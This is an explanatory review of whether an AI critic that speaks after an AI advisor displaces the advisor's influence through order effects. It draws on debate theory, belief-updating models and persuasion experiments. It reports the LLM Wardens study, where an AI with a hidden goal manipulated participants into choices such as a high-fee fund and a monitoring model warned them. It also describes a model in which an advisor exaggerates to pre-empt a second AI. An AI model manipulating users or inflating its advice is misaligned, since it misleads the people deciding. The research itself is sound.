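# When an AI critic has the last word: order effects on people who hear an AI advisor first

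## When an AI critic speaks after an AI advisor

An AI advisor recommends an option to someone who has a decision to make. An AI critic is a second system assigned to argue against that recommendation. The decision-maker, who in some experiments is another AI model, hears both and then chooses. Designers add the critic so that no single system steers the decision-maker. Whether this works depends on whether the decision-maker weighs the critic's message against the advisor's or follows it just because it came later and nobody replied.

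In a hypothetical case, a clinic manager asks an AI advisor whether to replace the clinic's booking software. The advisor recommends replacing it because staff would save ten hours a week, other clinics are happy with the supplier, and the contract fixes the price for three years. The AI critic then writes that the switch would take two months, that old patient records might not transfer, and that the price excludes technical support. The manager rejects the proposal. The critic may have found real problems, or the manager might have rejected almost any proposal after reading a page of unanswered objections.

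Commercial products already put an AI critic after an AI advisor. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes two modes of the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Critique, the default, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it before the user sees anything. In Council, two models from different companies each write a full report, which the user sees side by side, and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. Critique users read only the finished report, with the second model's emphasis already in it, so they don't encounter the advisor and the critic in turn. Microsoft tested the quality of the reports, not their influence on readers.

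### Why add a critic

The usual worry is over-reliance, or following AI advice when it is wrong, but people can also under-rely on advice by rejecting it when it is right. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested small groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI model deliberately trained on a biased sample. The model was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences. Some groups also got an AI devil's advocate. The version that argued against the model's prediction and replied to group members made the groups' reliance more appropriate, though mainly on ordinary cases and not on Black defendants with few earlier offences. Participants who worked with this critic performed best but rated their own performance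 lowest, which suggests that people's own sense of whether a critic helped them is poor evidence.

Organisations have long asked colleagues to play devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) summarises two reasons an AI might do this better. People argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and colleagues may come to dislike them for it. In the paper's experiment with 45 design students, those who faced an AI critic reported reconsidering their proposals more than those who reflected alone. Students who only worked through written prompts based on the same ideas also reported reconsidering more, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require a talking critic.

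In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people each make four decisions while talking with an AI: whom to hire, what file access to grant a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which of three simulated funds to buy. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of these conversations when there was no critic, and in 30.4% when a second, weaker model (the "warden") watched the conversation and sent the participant private warnings.

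The theoretical hope came earlier, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. If that holds, a judge who couldn't check an answer alone can still rely on the opposing AI to expose what is wrong with it.

That only works if the judge responds to the refutation and not just to the fact that somebody objected. If the clinic manager rejects every proposal that a critic attacks, the critic and whoever wrote its instructions take over from the advisor in steering the manager. Irving and colleagues raised a version of this problem. They said the method is failing if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, and they suggested checking for this by asking for the judge's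 opinion after different statements.

However, asking the judge for a view after each message might produce some of the swing that this check is supposed to detect. Stating a view after each message is called step-by-step judgement, and stating one only after all the messages is called end-of-sequence judgement. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found that people judging a criminal case favoured the side they heard last when they judged step by step, but not when they judged each side's evidence as a whole.

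### Three advantages in one position

In the clinic, the critic has three advantages. The manager hears it last, it responds to the advisor but the advisor doesn't respond to it, and what it says is negative. Any of these could explain the manager's refusal.

An order effect is the difference in decisions when people hear the same messages in the opposite order. Primacy favours the first message, and recency favours the last. Qiao and Lagnado describe both as errors of adjustment. People who revise their view too little give the early message too much weight, and people who revise it too much give the late message too much. Anchoring, in which a value or claim people have already heard pulls a later estimate towards it, usually favours the first speaker. A manager who doubts the advisor's estimate of ten hours a week may settle on seven, but would have guessed three without hearing it. So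 speaking last isn't obviously better than speaking first, and the experiments conflict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for instance, human judges of AI debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

A separate matter is that whoever speaks last can answer the other side without being answered. Irving and colleagues give an example about holidays. One agent recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If the exchange stops there, Alaska wins, but with one more turn the second agent would point out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In their proposal, the debate continues until one side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. In the clinic, it stops at the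 objection. In a sense it also stopped there in the warden experiment, because the advisor kept talking to the participant but never saw the warnings and so couldn't address them directly.

The content of the AI's message can also matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product descriptions from Amazon, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, with the order of the two randomized. Participants rated the product at every stage. The researchers edited the summaries so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features and differed only in the verdict on each. Negative summaries moved people more. The study's regression estimates suggest that a negative summary shown before the reviews shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for a positive one. When the summary came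 after the reviews, the shifts were about 0.6 for a negative summary and 0.2 for a positive one.

Some of that gap may arise because people who already like a camera can't move far up a five-point scale. A product summary also differs from an argument against an advisor. Still, a critic is assigned to write something negative, so its text probably has some of this advantage whether it comes first or second. The AI summaries also had less effect when they came second, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the last speaker simply won.

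Swapping the two speakers, the obvious way to test for an order effect, changes two things at once. If the critic writes first, the advisor gains both the final position and the chance to reply, so either could explain a change in decisions. The critic remains as negative as before. The swap also tends to change what the critic writes, since a remark that the price leaves out technical support makes little sense before anyone has mentioned the price. People are then no longer hearing the same messages in a different order.

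Simultaneous turns make it possible to separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of replying. In sequential turns, the second speaker sees what the first wrote in that round, while in simultaneous turns neither sees the other's text. If both systems write simultaneously and a coin toss decides which text the manager reads first, swapping the texts changes only their position. Comparing that result with the result from sequential turns then gives an idea of what the reply adds. The effect of negativity needs a separate comparison, for instance with a second system that speaks last and argues for the proposal. The proposed remedies also address different effects. A right of reply lets the advisor answer the critic, a random order gives each system an equal chance of speaking last, and neutral option lists address slanted content.

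### Displacement and legitimate persuasion

Framing is the selection, emphasis and wording that make one option look better without adding evidence. Everything the advisor and the critic told the clinic manager could be true and still be heavily framed. Participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) read an everyday description of framing, a warning that a language model may present information selectively and stress one side of an issue. Psychologists have long found that how much people heed advice also depends on the framing or context in which they get it, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) applies this finding to judges who use algorithmic risk scores.

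Displacement happens when the decision-maker adopts the critic's framing because of when or how the critic spoke, rather than because of its reasons. A change of mind alone doesn't prove displacement. If the critic correctly points out that the old patient records won't carry over, and the clinic needs them, the manager should reject the software.

Wachowiak and colleagues draw a related distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts and exploits cognitive biases. Displacement doesn't quite fit either category, because a critic can displace an advisor's framing without misrepresenting anything, and speaking last may be enough to do it.

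Their investment scenario shows how unclear this can be in practice. Participants had the stated goal of maximising their returns. In some conversations the AI broker was honest and argued for the best expected return. The warden amplified some participants' existing interest in limiting the worst-case loss and framed the broker's talk of expected returns as possible manipulation. Fear of a large loss is a reasonable motive in most people's lives, but in this task it pulled people away from their goal. Across all four scenarios, the warden's presence was associated with an 8.6-point drop in how often participants made the right choice with an honest AI. That is much smaller than the 35-point drop for the AI with a hidden goal, so the participants weren't simply obeying the warden. But it isn't known whether they were influenced by the warden's presence, the fact of an alert, or the advice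 in it. Simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, with AI models in place of people, suggest it was the advice, but the researchers want further user studies before concluding that.

One way to understand displacement is to keep the reasons the same and change only their order, since order doesn't affect how sound an argument is. Qiao and Lagnado say that in court, the same evidence should lead to similar conclusions whichever side presents first.

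A manager who knows that the critic has read the advisor's text, however, may sensibly take the critic's silence on a point as agreement. A small part of the order effect could therefore be reasonable inference when the turns are sequential. This doesn't apply to simultaneous turns, because the critic hasn't seen the advisor's text.

### Measuring an order effect

Suppose an experimenter gives the clinic's decision to three large groups of managers. These numbers are invented:

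| What the managers read | Share who reject the proposal |
|---|---|
| Advisor only | 25% |
| Advisor, then critic | 64% |
| Critic, then advisor | 46% |

The critic raises rejections more when it speaks last than when it speaks first, a recency effect of 64 − 46 = 18 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, it raises rejections by (64 + 46)/2 − 25 = 30 points compared with the group that didn't read it. Even when it speaks first, it raises them by 46 − 25 = 21 points.

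The 30 points include any effect that negative wording has regardless of position, so they don't measure good reasoning alone. The 18 points are a minimum for displacement, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. At least 18 managers in 100 would decide differently under the other order, and more would if some of them switch in the opposite direction.

These figures also don't show whether 46% or 64% is nearer the right answer. To find out, the experimenter needs some proposals known to be good and some known to be bad. If the critic increases rejections about equally for both kinds, the managers are following it. If rejections increase mainly for the bad proposals, the critic is helping them somewhat.

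How many people does such an experiment need? For a yes-or-no decision, the standard approximation for the number in each order is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rejection rates in the two orders. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 45% against 55% the formula gives about 390 people per order, or 780 in all. A reference table, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, lists 389 for the neighbouring comparison of 40% with 50%.

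The number of people needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. A 20-point gap, 40% against 60%, needs 99 people per order in the same table, and the invented 18-point effect needs about 120. A 5-point gap near 50% needs nearly 1,600. An experiment with 40 people per order can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more, so if it finds nothing, a 10-point order effect is still possible. Experiments need fewer people if they use ratings on a scale or collect several decisions from each person.

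Testing a remedy requires even more participants, because the experimenter has to compare the order effect with and without the remedy. If rejection rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-percentage-point reduction in the order effect takes roughly 785 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total.

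## What theory predicts about who speaks last

### Why order shouldn't matter, and one reason it can

Suppose the clinic manager starts out undecided about the booking software. The advisor's message is four times as likely to appear if the software is a good choice as it is if the software is a bad one, and the critic's message is equally strong in the other direction. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the manager's odds by four for the advisor and divides them by four for the critic. The manager ends at even odds whichever message came first. In logarithms the rule is a sum,

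$$\text{log odds after} = \text{log odds before} + e_{\text{advisor}} + e_{\text{critic}}$$

where each $e$ is the strength of one message, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, point out that ordinary probability theory can allow for order effects if the order itself is information. The order is informative when it determines who could answer whom. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of debates between AI systems, note that debaters can get away with much bolder claims when they are certain the opponent won't get a chance to respond. A sensible listener should therefore discount claims that nobody had a chance to answer.

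The manager should discount the critic's claim more when the advisor can't reply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the critic claims that old patient records won't transfer, and the manager had thought this as likely as not. If the critic always makes the claim when it is true, and half the time when it is false, the claim is 2-to-1 evidence and the manager should be 67% confident in it. If the advisor can reply, the critic risks a rebuttal. Suppose it therefore makes the claim only a quarter of the time when it is false, and the advisor rebuts four out of five false claims. When the claim is false, it now reaches the manager unrebutted only 5% of the time. An unrebutted claim is then 20-to-1 evidence, and the manager should be 95% confident in it, even though the critic's wording is the same.

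Both this discount and the practice of reading the critic's silence on a point as agreement count against the last speaker. A fully rational manager who heard identical messages in both orders should give slightly less weight, if anything, to whoever spoke last, so a recency effect is hard to defend as careful reading.

### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known account of how people depart from this ideal, the belief-adjustment model, in 1992. It represents a belief as a number $S$ between 0 and 1. In step-by-step judgement, the current belief is the anchor and each new message adjusts it:

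$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \alpha\, S_{k-1}\, s(x_k) \quad \text{if } s(x_k) \le 0$$

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1})\, s(x_k) \quad \text{if } s(x_k) > 0$$

Here $s(x_k)$ is how strongly the person feels the $k$-th message supports the proposal, from −1 to 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively.

For example, a manager might start with a belief of 0.5 and have both sensitivities at 1, with the advisor's message worth +0.6 and the critic's worth −0.6. If the advisor goes first, the manager's belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the critic then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

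| Order | Start | After first message | After second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, then critic | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Critic, then advisor | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The two messages are equally strong, but the manager ends up leaning towards whichever came last. A negative message removes a share of the existing belief, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. A positive message closes a share of the gap between the current belief and certainty, so it raises a weak belief more than a strong one. The first message therefore increases the effect of the second. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, identify this as the key mechanism behind order effects in the model.

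If the advisor's message has strength $a$ and the critic's has strength $c$, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by $\alpha\beta ac$, which is 0.36 here, whatever the starting belief. Halving both sensitivities cuts the gap to 0.09. If both messages support the proposal, the final belief is the same in either order. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) also report that the model predicts strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect when all the information points one way.

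Some experiments support this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when people themselves rated the conflicting items further apart. The effect persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Practice with feedback didn't remove order effects either in the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010). Participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, route and identification, and learned over many trials how reliable each clue was. Their later judgements still broadly followed the model.

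The equations also suggest that a longer exchange may not settle the manager's belief. If the advisor and the critic keep alternating with fresh messages of equal strength, the belief ends up swinging between about 0.71 after each advisor message and 0.29 after each critic message. Irving and colleagues treated such swings at the end of a debate as a sign of failure, but the model predicts them for an ordinary reader if sensitivity stays constant.

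All of this applies to messages that people read as evidence for or against a proposal. Hogarth and Einhorn used a different reference point for messages that people read as estimates, such as "the chance of success is 70%". The person then compares the message with their current belief and moves part of the way towards it:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - S_{k-1}\,]$$

Here $s(x_k)$ runs from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the size of the move. A manager who is already 90% confident becomes less confident on hearing 70%, even though 70% is favourable. When people hear estimates, the model predicts recency even if both systems support the proposal. This matters for AI advisors because many of them give a probability or a score.

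### Deciding once at the end

The clinic manager makes one decision after reading everything. For end-of-sequence judgement, Hogarth and Einhorn's model has the person combine the messages into a single evaluation and adjust the starting belief once:

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\, s(x_1, \dots, x_k)$$

The weight $w_k$ is $\alpha S_0$ if the combined evaluation is negative and $\beta(1 - S_0)$ if it is positive. If the two messages get equal weight, +0.6 and −0.6 cancel and the manager stays at 0.5 in either order. If the first message gets two-thirds of the weight, the combined evaluation is +0.2 when the advisor goes first, and the manager ends at 0.6. When the critic goes first, it is −0.2 and the manager ends at 0.4. This primacy effect comes entirely from the extra weight on the first message.

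People can only combine messages this way if they can hold them all in mind. With complex messages, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to revise their view as they went along, even if nobody asked for it until the end. In long series they expected sensitivity to fall as people tired, so that later messages would move them less. For conflicting evidence, their predictions were:

| | Short series, simple messages | Short series, complex messages | Long series |
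|---|---|---|---|
| View after each message | Recency | Recency | Shift towards primacy |
| One view at the end | Primacy | Recency | Shift towards primacy |

The model predicts that a critic with the last word does better than the advisor when the manager reads complex material, such as two dense pages about contracts and patient records. When the manager reads two short statements and decides once, it predicts that the advisor does better. But the equations don't define where simple ends and complex begins, so the model can accommodate either result unless the experimenter classifies the material beforehand.

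The contrast between the two rows is easier to test, and it fits Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case, where recency appeared only in step-by-step judgement. White and colleagues studied a related effect, in which rating one item changes how people judge the next. In earlier experiments, people who saw a positive item and then a negative one, such as two smartphone advertisements, judged the second more harshly if they had also rated the first. Four further experiments with opinion surveys, covering 868 people and 84 organisations, found the same kind of bias. Burns and colleagues describe a similar result for two opposed arguments, where the first counted for less in people's final judgement if they had rated it before reading the second. An interface that asks the manager to score the advisor's proposal before showing the critic's reply would probably increase the critic's influence.

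White and colleagues derived their prediction from a different theory, which borrows the probability rules of quantum mechanics but is not about quantum physics in the brain. In this theory, giving an opinion changes the opinion, just as a quantum measurement changes the state of the thing measured. Both this theory and a version of the belief-adjustment model could broadly reproduce the survey results, so those results don't favour one over the other.

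### Does the model hold up?

The broadest challenge comes from research on intelligence analysts. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of how an item's place in a sequence affects its influence, found no compelling evidence that this effect differs between intelligence work and other analysis. It identified accountability, reliance on recall, and the volume and type of information as conditions that likely matter, and concluded that the results undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. The table of predictions above omits accountability and recall, which would vary a great deal between real users of AI advice. For example, one manager might have to justify the purchase to a board and have both texts open on the screen, while another might only remember what a voice assistant said that morning.

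Psychologists have also questioned the usual textbook account of how people adjust from anchors. In that account, a person starts at the anchor, moves away in steps, and stops too soon, at the first value that seems plausible. People with less time should then take fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time in any of them.

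In their first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure lay above or below a certain number. That number was either twice the true length (a high hint) or half of it (a low hint). Estimates after high hints were on average about 1,570 km longer, although the rivers were about equally long, so the hints had a strong anchoring effect. But people who had to finish within two minutes didn't follow the hints significantly more than people with unlimited time. The hurried group took about half as long but reported feeling no more time pressure, which weakens the test. The other studies used different tasks and time limits, so one poor choice of limit is less likely to explain all four results. In the two that departed from the classical procedure, by using a visual scale or quick choices between two options, anchoring itself was mixed or absent.

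It is unclear how much of this carries over to an AI critic, because Hogarth and Einhorn's equations contain no variable for time and estimating a river's length is different from weighing an argument. The studies do weaken a common explanation of primacy, that people start from the advisor's claim and run out of effort before the critic has moved them far enough. They don't weaken the model's explanation of recency, which depends on how far the belief can fall.

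A third problem is that Burns and colleagues, in a reanalysis of earlier experiments and in two new ones, found that negative items affected people's response to later positive items more than the reverse. The belief-adjustment model can reproduce this only if the negative items are further from people's initial opinion than the positive ones. If the asymmetry also holds for AI critics, a critic that goes first would keep more of its influence than the table of worked numbers suggests, and swapping the speakers would do less to protect the advisor.

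### Recency as neglect of earlier beliefs

A rival explanation starts from Bayes' rule and changes one number. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, propose that people give too little weight to what they already believed:

$$\text{logit}(\text{new belief}) = \omega_1\,\text{logit}(\text{old belief}) + \omega_2\,\text{logit}(\text{evidence})$$

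The logit is another name for the log odds. When both weights are 1, the model describes the ideal reasoner. When $\omega_1$ is below 1, each new message reduces the influence of everything before it, which produces a recency effect.

Ashinoff and colleagues used an $\omega_1$ of 0.88 in simulations. With that value, an $\omega_2$ of 1 and the two 4-to-1 messages from the start of this section, the manager's belief ends at 0.46 if the critic comes last and 0.54 if the critic comes first. The gap is 8 points, compared with 36 in the belief-adjustment example. For the belief to end at 0.32 with the critic last, $\omega_1$ would have to fall to about 0.46.

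To test their account, Ashinoff and colleagues ran two online studies with coloured beads. A hidden box contained mostly blue or mostly green beads, and participants estimated which colour was in the majority before the first draw and after each of eight draws. Different trials showed the same beads in reverse order. In both studies, people relied more on recent beads and on beads that contradicted their current belief.

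The researchers found some support for an explanation in which recency is reasonable. If people have only an imprecise sense of what they believed earlier, they should rely on that belief less. This is different from forgetting the earlier evidence, because the beads already drawn stayed on the screen. Keeping the advisor's text visible beside the critic's may therefore not be enough to remove recency.

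Participants in these studies gave an estimate after every bead, so the belief-adjustment model also predicts recency here. The two accounts make different predictions when two messages both support the proposal but one is stronger. Neglect of earlier beliefs makes the order matter, while the belief-adjustment model predicts no difference unless people read the messages as estimates. Their predictions also differ for long exchanges. With $\omega_1$ at 0.88, the advisor's opening message keeps 28% of its weight after ten more messages, whereas Hogarth and Einhorn expected long series to shift the advantage back towards the first speaker.

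### The last mover in a formal debate

The accounts so far attribute the order effect to human psychology, but Kovařík and Carey show that the last speaker can have an advantage even when the judge updates correctly on every statement. In the simplest version of their model, two debaters know all the facts and take turns revealing one at a time until the judge's patience runs out. The judge revises their belief after each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. Each debater has given an answer in advance, and does better the closer the judge's final belief is to that answer and the further it is from the opponent's.

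Moving second can't hurt in such a game, because the second debater sees the first one's choice before choosing. Kovařík and Carey call the judge's final belief $\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow}$ when the debater arguing for a high probability goes first, and $\hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}$ when that debater goes second. With optimal play,

$$\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow} \le \hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}$$

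Suppose, for example, that the booking software is a good choice unless it has a problem that nobody can fix. The two possible problems are that the patient records might not transfer and that the price might exclude support. The manager gives each problem and each fix a 10% chance of existing. In fact both problems exist and both have fixes, so the software is a good choice. The advisor and the critic may each reveal one fact.

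If the advisor goes first, its best option is to reveal the fix for the records in advance. The critic then reveals the problem with support. The manager thinks that problem is unlikely to have a fix and ends at 10%. If the critic goes first and reveals the problem with the records, the advisor reveals the fix for it. The manager's only remaining worry is a support problem without a fix, which has a 10% × 90% = 9% chance, so the manager ends at 91%. Neither the advisor nor the critic lies in either case, but when the critic speaks last, it can raise a problem that the advisor has no chance to answer.

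Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 11 gives the size of the advantage. When the debate order is random, any answer between the two final beliefs is optimal, and if the debaters give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ in that range, the one who argues second gains $|a_1 - a_2|$. In the example, if the advisor answers 90% and the critic answers 10%, both answers are in range, so whoever argues second gains 0.8 and the other loses 0.8.

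They derive a test from this. If reversing the order changes the payoff significantly, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. Optimal debaters may give an answer at either end of the range, and the true answer can't be close to both ends, so the worst possible error is at least half the width of the range. In the example, this minimum is about 40 points. The actual worst error is 90 points, because the true answer is 100% and a critic can defend 10%.

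Passing the test proves much less, because the order effect can be zero even when the manager reaches the wrong conclusion. Suppose the software is good only if twenty conditions all hold, the manager gives each condition a 50% chance, and each side has five turns. All twenty do hold, but the advisor can confirm only five and the critic has no reason to confirm any. Whichever side speaks last, the manager stays almost certain that the software is bad.

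The last-mover advantage also disappears when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as in a list of pros and cons where no item changes the meaning of another. Each side then reveals its strongest items, and the total is the same whoever goes first. Rebuttals, however, depend on the claims they answer. A fix for the patient records means little to a manager who doesn't know about the problem. The structural advantage should therefore be largest when the two systems respond to each other's claims, which is what designers usually want from a critic.

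This structural advantage exists only when the systems write in sequence. If researchers swap the order of two fixed texts, any order effect comes from the readers. Kovařík and Carey also acknowledge that real debates might favour the first speaker through anchoring and framing, which their model leaves out.

### An advisor that expects a second AI

So far we have assumed that the advisor's message is roughly the same whether or not a critic follows. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an organisation's advisor, human or AI, tries to get the decision-maker to settle on a target estimate $r$, which may be the true value or whatever suits the organisation. With probability $p$, the decision-maker also consults a personal AI assistant. The advisor can predict what the assistant will recommend, for instance by asking it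 the same question.

The decision-maker averages their own prior estimate $\mu_0$, the advisor's recommendation and, if they consulted it, the assistant's recommendation $S_P$. The weights are 1, $r_E$ and $r_P$, which reflect how precise the decision-maker thinks each source is. The advisor's best recommendation is then

$$S_E^* = r + \frac{1}{r_E}(r - \mu_0) + \Delta\,(r - S_P)$$

The second term corrects for the decision-maker's prior estimate. The third pushes away from the assistant's recommendation, by an amount $\Delta$ that grows with the chance of a consultation:

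$$\Delta = \frac{r_P}{r_E} \cdot \frac{p\,W_0^2}{p\,W_0^2 + (1-p)\,W_1^2}$$

Here $W_0 = 1 + r_E$ is the sum of the weights without the assistant, and $W_1 = W_0 + r_P$ is the sum with it.

Suppose the clinic's software would really save six hours a week, and the manager already expects that. The advisor wants the manager to end up with this correct estimate, but the second AI will say three hours. All the weights are 1. If the manager never consults the second AI, the advisor truthfully says six. If the manager always consults it, the advisor says nine, because the average of six, nine and three is six. If there is a 50% chance that the manager consults it, the advisor says about 6.9. The manager then overestimates the saving at about 6.5 hours without the second AI and underestimates it at about 5.3 hours with it.

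The advisor's expected loss, measured as the squared distance from its target, is therefore zero when the second AI is never or always consulted, and highest in between. In this example, it peaks when the manager consults the second AI 60% of the time. If the chance of a consultation stays fixed, more trust in the second AI always increases the loss, but not always the exaggeration. Once the second AI dominates the decisions of people who consult it, exaggerating has little effect on them and still misleads people who don't.

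Both recommendations arrive at the same time in this model, so it can't show who benefits from speaking last. The second AI also doesn't respond to the advisor, so it isn't a critic. The manager takes the advisor's number at face value, whereas someone who suspected it was inflated would presumably discount it. But the model identifies a drawback of adding a critic that the other theories leave out. An advisor that can foresee the objections has a reason to overstate its case beforehand, even if its only goal is for the manager to end up with the right number.

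## Persuasion experiments with two opposed messages

### The search for a general law

In 1925, Frederick Lund gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue, then a second document arguing the other side. The document they read first influenced them more, whichever side it argued. Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". If this law held generally, an AI critic that follows an advisor would be at a disadvantage.

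In 1950, however, a researcher named Cromwell reported that later arguments had more effect. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale took up the question in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither.

Researchers then looked for the conditions that produce each result. In 1961, Robert Lana gave some people a long talk about an unfamiliar topic, some a short talk, and others no talk. Twelve days later, they all heard arguments for and against. People who had heard the long talk sided more with whichever argument came first, and people who had heard no talk sided more with whichever came last. In 1963, Lana found a primacy effect among college students on a controversial topic but no order effect on an uncontroversial one. High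 school students given the same texts showed no order effect on either topic.

### Time between the messages and before the decision

Timing is the most useful of these conditions for an AI critic. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a 1959 experiment in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell edited the transcript of a court case about a defective vaporizer. They put all the material supporting the plaintiff into one long block and all the material supporting the other side into another, so they could vary how long people waited between the two blocks and before giving a judgement.

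When people heard both blocks back to back, the order made no difference if they judged the case immediately, but they favoured the side they had heard first if they judged it a week later. When a week separated the blocks and they judged the case straight after the second, they favoured the side they had heard last.

Forgetting could explain the recency effect, since people who waited a week between the blocks remembered much more of the second. People tend to forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If both messages fade in the same way, the newer one has its biggest advantage when it is still fresh and the older one has had a week to fade. But forgetting alone can't explain the primacy effect, because the first message would never become stronger than the second unless it also faded more slowly.

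In an invented example of two such forgetting curves, both messages have a strength of 100 when fresh. The first falls to 60 after one week and 45 after two, and the second falls to 50 after one week.

| Gap between messages | Delay before judgement | First message | Second message | Predicted order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | None | 60 | 100 | Strong recency |
| One week | One week | 45 | 50 | Weak recency |
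| None | None | 100 | 100 | None |
| None | One week | 60 | 50 | Primacy |

It is easy to choose forgetting curves that fit Miller and Campbell's results, so the fit is weak evidence that forgetting is the cause. A better test is whether people who remember more of a message are also more persuaded by it. The few studies that had tested this directly by the mid-1960s, including Miller and Campbell's, gave surprisingly little support to the idea that persuasion depends on memory. The timing results could still be right even if memory doesn't explain them.

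The following predictions about the clinic manager are inferences from one experiment about a trial. An AI critic usually replies within seconds, so if the manager decides straight away, the timing alone shouldn't favour either system. If the manager reads both texts on Monday and decides the following Monday, the advisor should benefit. If the critic is a scheduled review that arrives a week after the recommendation, and the manager decides on receiving it, the critic should benefit.

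The manager can also reopen the advisor's text, which should weaken any effect that depends on forgetting. A company that schedules a later review could attach the original recommendation to it, so that the manager can read both just before deciding. If the manager does reread the recommendation, the situation would be closer to Miller and Campbell's back-to-back condition, even after a week's gap.

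### How carefully people think

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that differences in how much people think about the messages explain many of the conflicting results. In two experiments, they varied the order of two opposed messages and the topic's personal relevance to participants. The first message had more influence on the final judgement when conditions encouraged careful thought, and the second had more when conditions discouraged it.

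One explanation is that people who think through the first message come up with their own reasons for agreeing with it and have those reasons in mind when they read the second. People who only skim the first message have fewer reasons to resist the second. An experiment that Haugtvedt and Richard Petty published in 1992 fits this explanation. They compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. The first message persuaded both groups equally, but a weak opposing message then changed the views only of the people who don't enjoy it.

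A manager who skims dozens of routine purchase requests may therefore be more likely to follow the critic than one who has studied the advisor's proposal closely. Asking managers to think harder might help keep the critic from displacing the advisor's message, but it could also entrench whatever the advisor told them. Sticking with the first message is not always a mistake, though. In the 1992 experiment the second message was weak, so the people who ignored it were arguably judging it correctly.

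The layout of the arguments can reverse the pattern. In 2001, Petty, Wegener and two colleagues gave people arguments for and against an exam policy, either grouped into chunks or not. With the grouped arguments, people who enjoy effortful thinking showed primacy and the others showed recency. With the ungrouped arguments, it was the other way round. An interface with separate panels for the advisor and the critic is more like the grouped version, whereas a long chat that mixes the two systems' points is more like the ungrouped one. If the result carries over, designers need to know how the interface presents the text to predict which system a careful reader will favour.

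### Giving an opinion between the messages

Asking people for an opinion between two messages can apparently create an order effect. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people in total, all of whom believed that homeopathy works. Most of them read two texts, one about individual studies supporting homeopathy and the other about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. After each text, they rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy is.

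In all three experiments, people who read the supportive studies first and the consensus second were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that homeopathy doesn't work than people who read the texts in the opposite order. In the third experiment, other participants read the same two texts without rating anything in between. For them, the difference was about 3 points in the opposite direction and wasn't statistically significant.

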